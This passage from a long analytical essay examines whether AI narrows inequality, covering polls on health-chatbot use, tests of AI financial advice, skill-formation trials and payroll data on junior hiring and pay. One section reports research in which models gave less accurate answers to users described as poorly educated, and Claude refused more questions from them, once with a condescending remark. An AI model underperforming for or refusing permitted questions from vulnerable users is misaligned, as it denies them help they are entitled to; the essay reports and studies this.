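If L's users get answers as good as H's, the gap narrows by 0.012 even though L uses AI less, because L's users would otherwise have had no advice. If their answers are poorer, the gap widens by 0.012. H uses AI 1.5 times as much as L, so the gap narrows only if L's users gain more than 1.5 times as much as H's, which here means more than 0.06 each.

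What the AI replaces can also reverse the result. Suppose a third of L's users would otherwise have seen a doctor and do 0.05 worse with AI, while the rest still gain 0.10. The average gain among L's users is then 0.05, and the gain across all of L is 0.015, slightly less than H's. The gap widens a little, even though the AI's answers are no worse than before.

Bean and colleagues compared AI mostly with search engines, and Cruces and colleagues compared it with people's unaided work, so neither result applies to someone who would otherwise have gone to a professional. The formula also leaves out people who don't use AI, who might benefit, for example, if other patients' use of chatbots freed up appointments.

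### Who asks AI about health

KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organization, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March. In the past year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their health, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine.

Texas 2036, a policy organization citing the same poll, reports that 40% of people without health insurance used AI, compared with 31% of the insured. The difference seems to come from mental health, for which 30% of the uninsured and 14% of the insured had turned to AI. KFF found no difference by insurance in questions about physical health. Age may account for some of the difference, because the uninsured tend to be younger and people under 30 were more than three times as likely as those over 50 to ask AI about their mental health.

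Among AI users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said that being unable to afford a health professional was a major reason for using AI, compared with 19% of all users. A quarter of these lower-income users gave the lack of a regular provider as a major reason. People who use AI for these reasons are the most likely to get no advice without it, like group L in the example. Overall, 32% of adults used AI. If 19% of them did so largely because of cost, that is only about 6% of all adults.

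Most users had other reasons. Of all users, 65% wanted a quick answer, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see someone. For them AI probably replaced a web search, or came before an appointment they would have made anyway. Using AI instead of a search doesn't necessarily help, since Bean's chatbot users did no better than people who mostly searched the web.

Of those who asked AI about their physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other professional about it, as did 42% of those who asked about their mental health. Many of the others may have had a cold that needed no doctor, and some may have had no doctor to see, so these figures don't show how many people used a chatbot in place of a doctor. To fill in the formula, a poll would have to ask people what they would have done without AI, and they might not know.

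KFF polled another 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The share was about three in ten across income and education groups. The poll's summary still describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes and more education, so there may be a difference, but it can't be large. The pattern was clearer for social media, which 40% of people with incomes of $40,000 or less used monthly for health information. If some of them switched from social media to a chatbot, they might gain more than people who switched from a good medical website.

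Polls word their questions differently, so their totals differ. About two in ten adults told the Pew Research Center that they get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026).

### Why both low literacy and high education can go with more use

*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* (Reading Turchioe, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 574 Americans aged 50 and over. People with inadequate health literacy were more likely to have asked ChatGPT for medical information, but so were people with a degree. The first finding seems to contradict the idea that better-educated people use AI more, while the second supports it.

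| | Had used ChatGPT for medical information | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate health literacy | 60% | (comparison group) |
| Inadequate health literacy | 79% | 2.36 |
| High school or less | 50% | (comparison group) |
| Bachelor's degree | 64% | 1.66 |
| Graduate degree | 76% | 2.57 |

By the raw shares, people with inadequate health literacy were about 1.3 times as likely to use ChatGPT, not 2.36 times. The 2.36 is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the share who do something divided by the share who don't) and makes differences look large when most people do it.

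The two findings are compatible because education and health literacy differ. A retired engineer may be comfortable with new software and still find a cardiologist's letter baffling. People who struggle with medical information have more reason to ask for help, while people with more schooling may find it easier to start using ChatGPT. Reading Turchioe and colleagues estimated both effects together, so each is adjusted for the other. They did not adjust for how ill people were, and someone with a complicated illness may both find medical information harder to understand and ask ChatGPT more.

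The sample also limits what the survey shows about people with the lowest health literacy. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and 93% of them went online more than once a day. Older people with low health literacy who rarely use the internet are missing, and they are probably the least likely to use ChatGPT. The share of participants with adequate health literacy is also unclear, since it is 71% in the paper's text but 80% according to the counts in its table.

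Better-off people may still get more from each use. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, and graduates and people earning $90,000 or more were more confident. Monthly users were also more confident than people who rarely or never used AI for health (69% against 51%). KFF did not test whether respondents could do it, and in Caplin's experiment most people overrated themselves.

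If about three in ten people use AI for health regardless of income or schooling, the usage shares in the formula nearly cancel out. Whether the gap narrows then depends on how much each user gains, which depends partly on whether everyone gets equally good answers.

### Whether a model answers everyone equally well

Two people who need the same advice can get different answers because the AI assumes different things about them or because they word the question differently. These causes need different fixes, because a developer can train a model not to react to a user's gender, but the model still has to respond to what the user writes.

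Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how a description of the user affects models' answers. They put a short biography before multiple-choice questions and kept the questions the same. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

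On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or poor English than when there was no biography. The drop was largest when it described both. On the science questions the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's could be due to chance. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from users described as poorly educated foreigners, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models did not refuse these users more often. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the topic seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", but it answered the same question for other users.

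Few people give a chatbot a biography of themselves, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated with an LLM may have been caricatures. But chatbots can now store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have information about a user's schooling even if the user doesn't mention it again. One explanation the researchers offer is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers. Raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which could train a model to give such users worse answers.

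These models are now more than two years old. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested newer ones, and looked at how people write instead of who they say they are. The researchers turned 174,000 real requests for writing help into about 191,000 English versions of varying fluency, and gave them to 34 models that anyone can download. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but they did mirror the vocabulary and style of the request, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse replies than the most fluent.

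A job applicant who writes to the AI in plain, halting English may therefore get a plain, halting cover letter, the opposite of what the levelling view predicts for writing. Noy and Zhang's study would not have revealed this problem because all the professionals in it were college-educated. A medical explanation that matched the user's simple wording, though, might be easier to understand. The test covered writing tasks, so it can't show whether less fluent users also get less accurate facts.

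Researchers have run similar tests for race and gender. In 2024, Stanford researchers found that GPT-4 and other models gave less favourable advice about people whose names are common among women and racial minorities, according to SmarterArticles' *Same Question, Smaller Answer* (2026). The best recent evidence on whether this persists comes from advice about money.

### What people ask about money

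*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which about half of American and British adults have used AI for financial guidance. That may already be more than the share who consult a human adviser. Human advisers are often expensive, and some earn commission on what they sell. For people with little money, the realistic alternative to AI is often no advice.

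The researchers, from MIT and Stanford, wanted to know what would happen to people who followed an AI's advice for decades. No trial could run that long, so they combined real questions with a simulation:

1. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and ask it how much to spend and how to invest. After quality checks, 952 people's prompts remained.
2. They simulated people who earn, lose jobs, invest and age under realistic conditions.
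3. For each simulated person in each year, they picked a real prompt at random from someone of similar age, income and employment, and updated its figures to fit the simulated person.
4. GPT-5.2 answered the prompt, a second model turned the advice into amounts to save and invest, and the simulated person followed it.

Following the advice gave good results on average. A third of the real respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice invested in shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost all had saved more than $10,000 by age 30. If people with little financial knowledge are now the furthest from saving and investing this way, they have the most to gain from the advice.

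Choukhmane and colleagues then reran the simulation using only one group's prompts at a time. Incomes, job losses and market returns were identical in every run, so any difference came from what people wrote and how GPT-5.2 replied.

| Prompts written by | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People with lower financial literacy, compared with higher | 4.1% lower ($46,000) | 1.64 points less of their money in shares |
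| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower ($100,000) | 4.3% less in accumulated savings |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower ($60,000) | 2.94 points less of their money in shares |

The literacy gap probably understates the difference between novices and experts, because anyone who got even one of five test questions wrong counted as having lower literacy. On the other hand, advice that leads to more wealth at 60 isn't necessarily better. Shares earn more on average but can fall sharply, and safe investments may be right for a cautious person who asks for them.

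The simulation also doesn't show whether AI advice widens the gap. The groups still differ by 4.1% when both follow the advice, but the gap without AI could easily be larger.

To find out why men and women got different advice, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman", chosen at random, to the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended 0.96 points less in diversified share funds in a given year when a woman had written the prompt, whatever the label. The label "I am a woman" lowered the recommendation by another 0.54 points, whoever had written the prompt. So about two-thirds of the difference came from what people wrote and one-third from the label. Men wrote more often about shares and investment strategies, and women about debt and safe savings accounts.

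Explicit labels for race made almost no difference to the recommendations. This is more encouraging than the 2024 results on names. However, the two tests covered different kinds of advice, and a name may affect a model differently from a label.

A consistent tilt of 1.5 points towards safer investments adds up over the years, even though it is smaller than the variation between answers to the same prompt. When the researchers sent the same prompt to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation), but this random variation tends to even out over time.

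The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so better models don't seem to be removing these differences quickly. Better prompts help in some ways. When simulated people lost their jobs, the advice was to cut spending by about as much as their income had fallen, roughly half, even if they had savings to live on. The recommended cuts were smaller when the researchers used a detailed prompt that listed the person's full finances and asked for professional advice, but few ordinary users would know to write such a prompt.

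### What a model assumes when people leave things out

An AI has to guess whatever the user does not mention. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, studied those guesses by asking GPT-4o for financial advice for invented Indian people. Only details such as gender, caste, education and age changed between requests. The prompts did not include how much money each person had, so the model had to estimate their wealth, income and savings, both now and after following its advice.

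GPT-4o assumed that men started with 60.1% more than otherwise identical women, and projected that they would still have 46.8% more after taking the advice. The percentage gap narrowed, but SmarterArticles points out that the gap in rupees grew from 99,300 to 123,300. The model also projected lower resources for people from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes than for others. It gave men more advice about investing and starting businesses, and women more about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy.

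These figures measure the model's assumptions, not anyone's real finances. Indian women have less wealth than men on average, so a guess that reflects this may be accurate. But a woman with money to invest could be harmed by advice meant for someone without any. Mahajan tested only GPT-4o, which is an old model.

Mahajan reports that the gap after advice fell to 7.9% when the prompt also named the person's district, and suggests that the model relies less on gender when it has more information. That is plausible, but the evidence is shaky. All the prompts with districts used a single age, while the others covered ages 18 to 70, and GPT-4o assumed that the oldest people had about fifty times the wealth of 25-year-olds. The averages in Mahajan's own table also imply that the gap after advice was larger with the district (about 47%) than without it (about 38%).

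Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found no evidence of discrimination by gender. They asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 invented investors, and the recommended portfolios had performed about as well in the past as professionally managed benchmarks. The profiles stated each investor's attitude to risk and investment experience, so the models had less to guess. The researchers could also have missed a small difference. Choukhmane and colleagues cite another study of 33 models in which the recommended proportion in shares was 1.8 percentage points lower for women.

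If models fall back on stereotypes mainly when information is missing, users who don't know what information to give are most at risk. This is one way group L's gain could fall from 0.10 to 0.02 in the worked example.

### Whether people act on it

The simulation assumed that everyone acted on the advice. Two studies from November 2026 looked at what people actually do with it.

For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. They randomly assigned each person to learn the actual rate of past inflation, talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending, do both, or do neither. Those who talked to the assistant mostly asked about their household budgets, and it generally told them to spend less.

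The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged and their uncertainty about inflation as high as before. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that households may know what is going to happen without knowing what to do about it, and that they can learn this from advice. This fits the view that AI advice narrows gaps, but it also means that bad advice could change spending just as easily. Cutting back, for example, isn't always good advice for a family that has already cut what it can.

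*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses records from an American wealth-management platform that added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The records link each customer's conversations with the assistant to their trades. Baldinger compared changes in investors' trading after they began using the assistant with changes among other investors over the same period.

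Users moved 7.6 percentage points of their purchases from individual shares into index funds, which spread money across a whole market. Baldinger measured the return that investors lose by holding too few different investments for the risk they take. This loss fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified investors. On a $100,000 portfolio, that is $430 and $1,010 a year in expected returns.

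This is the levelling pattern, measured by diversification instead of knowledge. Investors with unusually lopsided portfolios might have evened them out without AI, so regression to the mean could explain part of the larger figure.

In *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026), Gupta, who supervised Baldinger's research, explains why the advice worked. The platform gave the model each customer's holdings, so customers did not have to describe them. They were also more likely to follow answers that referred to their own portfolios. Customers asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their messages, but the AI recommended one in 18% of its answers. The AI brought up index funds itself, so customers did not need to know that these were a sensible choice.

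Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. Some would have bought the same thing anyway, but an accidental test suggests that the advice itself influenced purchases. In December 2025 the platform told the AI to recommend specific investments more often, and it reversed this a month later. The share of purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points after the first change and fell by 8 after the second.

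Gupta compares the average benefit of 43 basis points to the existing gap in returns between investors who are good with numbers and those who are not. The assistant would close a gap of that size if only the less numerate used it. If both groups used it and gained equally, the gap would stay the same.

The study also covers only people who already had investments and had signed up to a service that manages them. A gain of 43 basis points doesn't help someone without savings. AI advice could therefore narrow the gap among investors while widening the gap between investors and everyone else, unless it also helps people start to save.

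## Whether narrower gaps last in skills, hiring and pay

An investor who moves money into an index fund on an AI's advice keeps the benefit even if they never use the AI again. But if novices at a task catch up with experts only while they have the AI, the gap reopens when the AI goes down, when an exam forbids it, or when it can't handle a problem.

Even if AI makes novices as productive as experts in the jobs they hold, employers may hire fewer novices, or pay everyone less for a skill that has become common. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly capture how people use skills they already have, not whether the next generation is acquiring them. The evidence on skills therefore comes mainly from short experiments, while the evidence on hiring and pay comes mainly from employment records, which can't show what anyone learned.

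### Learning a new tool with an AI assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once. None had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

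The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, but everyone in it completed the second task, compared with 22 of the 26 people without AI.

The groups differed most on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI got better at this because they made more errors and had to fix them. If so, using the assistant hindered the skill that people need to check an AI's code.

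The trial can't show whether beginners lose more than experienced programmers, because only four participants had been coding for less than four years. People without AI did better at every level of experience. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had at least seven years' experience. All of them, however, were new to the Trio library. An expert who already knows a library loses little by letting AI write the code, while a newcomer gives up a chance to learn it. An assistant could therefore make the two equally productive now and still slow the newcomer's progress towards expertise.

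How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
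| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took slightly less time. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect curiosity or ability rather than the approach itself. Curiosity or ability may also explain why the Argentine participants who took their time with the assistant understood more afterwards.

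Competitive programming provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The results suggest that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Both groups can produce the same work with AI, so an employer who sees only that work can't tell who has learned anything.

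### Performance after the AI is gone

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students one of two versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. GPT Base worked like an ordinary chatbot, while GPT Tutor had safeguards meant to protect learning. GPT Base raised performance during practice by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but the gains its users made in practice did not carry over to work without AI.

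In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in adults. In three randomized trials with 1,222 Americans, one group did fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each fraction problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

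| Trial | Solved without AI: never had it | Solved without AI: had just used it | Skipped: never had it | Skipped: had just used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second trial | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

Participants faced no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skipped problem as a sign of giving up. They suggest that quick answers from AI make unaided work feel slower and harder.

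The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve three without knowing any fractions, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. In the second trial the researchers tested everyone before the AI became available, and the difference in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could be due to chance.

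In the second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mostly used the AI to get answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI, and those who had ignored it solved 89%. Having an AI they did not use can't have made this last group better at fractions, so the groups must have differed in ability or effort to begin with.

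All these groups had scored about equally well on the short test beforehand, between 71% and 78%. That is weak evidence against the idea that less skilled people are more likely to use AI in the harmful way, because the test had only three easy questions and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who got all three wrong. The results therefore leave out the least skilled people, whose losses matter most for the gap.

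Other evidence suggests that novices may rely on AI more. The weakest agents at Alibaba used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest, and less educated participants in Argentina were more likely to paste in its text whole. If using AI this way means people practice less, novices, who have the most to learn, would lose the most practice.

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, so their study can't show whether the harm lasts. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a trial in which students who studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than students who studied without it. It also cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose judgment gradually dulled as they used AI. Experts can lose skill too, which would narrow the gap without helping novices.

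AI advice does not always erode skill. The support agents who had followed their assistant's suggestions closely for three months stayed faster during outages, and the less educated participants in Argentina kept a small benefit. Those agents saw good replies to the same kinds of problem for months and dealt with each customer themselves, whereas Liu's participants could get an answer without reading the question. AI advice often erodes skill when people can finish the task without thinking about it.

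### How levelling now could widen gaps later

Caosun and Aral use a mathematical model to work out what could happen over years. A worker has a current skill S and a potential P, the skill they would eventually reach through practice. They use AI for a share u of their work, from 0 to 1. Their output is:

Output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is the work the person still does. In the second part, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, β is how much more it adds for skilled users, and γ reflects the fact that people hand over the easiest tasks first. If β is below 1, the AI helps less skilled workers more, as the levelling view predicts. Skill changes each year by:

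Change in skill = κ × [P(1 − u) − S]

Here κ is the speed at which people learn and forget. If someone uses AI for half their work, their skill drifts towards half its potential, and if they use it for everything, their skill drifts towards zero.

Caosun and Aral illustrate one outcome with α = 2.5, β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.1 and a potential of P = 5. Suppose a novice with skill 1 and an experienced worker with skill 3 both have this potential, and each uses the amount of AI that maximizes output today. The novice starts by using AI for 90% of the work and the experienced worker for 20%.

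| | Novice | Experienced worker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, without AI | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| At the start, with AI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Eventually, with AI | 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Eventually, without AI | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A trial at the start would find that AI had narrowed the gap by about 40%. But the novice hardly practises, so their skill falls, which makes using even more AI look worthwhile. The experienced worker keeps practising and needs the AI less and less. In the end the novice has no skill left and the gap is wider than ever. Without AI, the novice would have caught up completely.

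If β is above 1, skilled workers are the ones who gain more from the AI, so they use it more, get less practice and lose skill, while less skilled workers keep practising. Workers with equal potential end up equally skilled. In this model, an AI's initial effect on the gap, whether narrowing or widening, can reverse over time.

Caosun and Aral's example depends on the novice being short-sighted. With future output discounted at 10% a year, as in the example, the novice would produce 30 units over a career by practising without AI and 16.5 by handing all the work to AI, so a novice who planned ahead would practise. The skill level at which Caosun and Aral say workers' paths divide, 1.67, is also what the equations give for someone who considers only today's output.

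Many workplaces reward short-term thinking. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker who plans a ten-year career, using a tool that favours skilled users. The manager would have the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while the worker would choose 14%. The worker's skill would settle at 75% of its potential under the manager's choice and 86% under the worker's.

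The model's main weakness is its assumption that using AI always reduces skill. The support agents who learned from their assistant and the programmers who asked about concepts don't fit it. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that they leave out AI that teaches, as well as new skills people might gain by working with AI. Their advice to firms is still sensible. They suggest letting juniors learn the work before giving them AI, having people write their own analysis before they see the AI's, and testing them regularly without it.

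### Fewer openings for juniors

Suppose 100 novices become 36% more productive, as the weakest fifth of the support agents did. If the number of customer problems stays the same, 74 novices can do the work. But the company might instead take on more customers or move novices to harder problems. A narrower gap in output doesn't show that novices as a group are better off, because some may never be hired.

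*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) divides AI's effect on junior jobs into three parts. AI takes over some junior tasks and reduces the number of juniors needed for the rest, but it may also make juniors capable enough to take over some of their seniors' work.

One study used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if the firm had advertised for someone to build the technology into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

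Junior employment moved in parallel at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which rules out firm-wide problems as the cause, gave a similar figure.

The adopters mostly hired fewer juniors. The juniors they already had became slightly less likely to leave, relative to those at other firms, and slightly more likely to be promoted. Novices already at a firm may therefore benefit from AI while those outside find it harder to get hired.

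After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopting firms' job advertisements for junior roles. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of senior tasks moving to juniors. So far, this counts against the hope that AI will let novices do experts' work.

The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over. If firms overestimated the technology, the fall could be temporary. Firms also chose whether to adopt AI, so some other difference between adopters and non-adopters may have contributed. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that rising interest rates explain the result.

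### What payroll records show

The most recent large study of hiring, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. (Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of support agents.) The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The study divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks an LLM could help with.

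From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. More experienced workers show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, with no sign of mass job losses. As in the résumé data, employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

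Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell where AI mostly did the task. The original usage data showed no such fall where AI mostly helped, though newer data are less clear. If the distinction holds, AI advice is not causing the fall in young workers' employment. But the same models can both help with a task and do it, and an employer who sees an assistant draft good replies may decide to let it send them.

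These results need caution, partly because exposed occupations employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from 18 points to 9. They argue that this comparison could hide part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college. The smaller gap could equally mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates.

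The trend also began before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30, so nearly half of the fall reversed the earlier rise. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 is only about 2 points, small enough to be chance, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. Other economists, using online profiles and job advertisements, attribute much of the fall in junior hiring to remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not confirm this in their own data.

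*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* also reports that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how researchers set them up. It presents the gap as a warning sign without claiming to prove that AI caused it. That seems right. The gap kept growing after interest rates peaked, which counts against some of the rival explanations, but the true national figure is probably smaller than 19%.

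### No visible effect in Denmark

Danish records show much less change. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly government records through December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported being more productive. Yet the study finds no effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release and reports the same result for early-career jobs.

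The lack of an effect on early-career jobs in Denmark is the most direct challenge to the American findings. Danish firms may have reacted differently, but the Danish records also stop early, and since 2024 the American shortfall has grown and AI has become far more capable. Timing can't explain all of the difference, though, because Hosseini and Lichtinger found a large fall at American adopters by the end of 2024. The two studies also define adoption differently. An employer that gives staff a chatbot may not plan to reorganize the work, but one that recruits a specialist to build AI into its operations probably does.

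The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now tracks the American payroll figures continuously. It can show whether the gap keeps growing, but not what causes it.

### Why equal output need not mean equal pay

Workers who do the same job for the same employer and produce the same amount usually earn similar wages. If AI helps novices produce as much as experts, the pay gap may close because experts' pay falls rather than because novices' pay rises.

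Suppose a novice translator completes 40 documents a month and an expert 80, at $50 each, so they earn $2,000 and $4,000. With AI, the novice completes 80 and the expert 100. If the price stays at $50, the novice's income doubles to $4,000 and the expert's rises to $5,000. But if translators now produce far more than clients want, the price may fall, say to $25. The novice then earns $2,000 for twice the original output, and the expert earns $2,500. The gap between their incomes narrows from $2,000 to $500, but the novice earns no more than before and the expert earns less.

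In a second paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) call this kind of contest a "productivity–scarcity race". AI makes people in an occupation more productive, which tends to raise their wages. It also reduces the expertise needed to enter, so more people can compete for the work, which tends to lower wages.

If AI mostly raises the output of well-paid office workers, gaps can shrink within each office but grow across the economy. A trial might show that AI makes junior lawyers as productive as senior ones, but a chatbot barely affects a cleaner's work. Lichtinger reports suggestive evidence from joint work with Hosseini that predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that need more expertise.

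Workers may receive little of the gain. According to The Decoder's *Chatbots like ChatGPT have not led to significant changes in wages*, which covers the 2025 version of the Danish study, chatbots saved workers an average of 2.8% of their time, and only 3 to 7% of that saving showed up as higher wages. For someone who earns $50,000, that is a raise of roughly $40 to $100 a year. The rest could go to employers as profit, to customers as lower prices or to workers as a lighter workload. If most of it goes to the owners of firms and AI companies, as Leigh expects, inequality could rise even if wages became more equal.

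American pay has not changed much so far either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between occupations more and less exposed to AI, for young or older workers. Wages may adjust slowly, or opposing effects may cancel out, because AI removes some tasks that need expertise and some that don't. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs.

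Their results on knowledge also complicate the levelling view. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on what people can learn from books and courses, but this pattern disappears when the researchers allow for the share of graduates. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, and this pattern remains after the same adjustment. The support-agent study suggested that AI could pass the best workers' tacit knowledge to everyone else, which should make it less scarce, but the payroll data suggest that employers in most jobs still value the people who have it.

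### Whether AI will narrow wages

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) makes the strongest case that levelling will reach pay. Their model covers the whole labour market, with workers who have several kinds of skill, choose occupations and learn on the job. Each occupation combines several tasks, and people are more productive when their skills match what those tasks require. They estimated the model with data that follow the same workers over time and a new database of the skills each task needs.

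In the model, AI can make a person better at a task, take the task over or simplify it so that it needs less skill. In every scenario, from slow to rapid progress in AI, wage inequality falls and average wages rise. Most of the fall in inequality comes from simplification, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they couldn't get before. For example, someone who could never have qualified as a bookkeeper might do the job if AI handled the accounting rules. Less skilled workers also face the highest costs of adopting AI, so inequality falls by less than it otherwise would.

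A support agent who catches up with a colleague earns a little more at best, but a person who moves into a better occupation can earn much more. Short experiments inside a firm can't detect that larger gain, so AI could reduce inequality more than the trials suggest.

Hosseini and Lichtinger give the best reply. They accept that lower entry barriers compress wages, but in their model predicted productivity gains widen wage gaps, so the overall effect depends on which force is stronger. Jobs that need less skill may also need fewer workers, or none, and simpler tasks help outsiders only if employers hire them. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, firms that adopted AI have so far hired fewer juniors and kept senior work with senior staff.

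That evidence does not refute Althoff and Reichardt's model. Hosseini and Lichtinger followed junior staff at firms during the first two years of a new technology, whereas the model describes workers who change occupations over much longer periods. A shop assistant who becomes a bookkeeper would do little to change the number of entry-level jobs at a large technology company. But the model also assumes that people keep learning on the job. If novices use AI as Shen and Tamkin's weakest scorers did, they may enter better occupations and then fail to advance.

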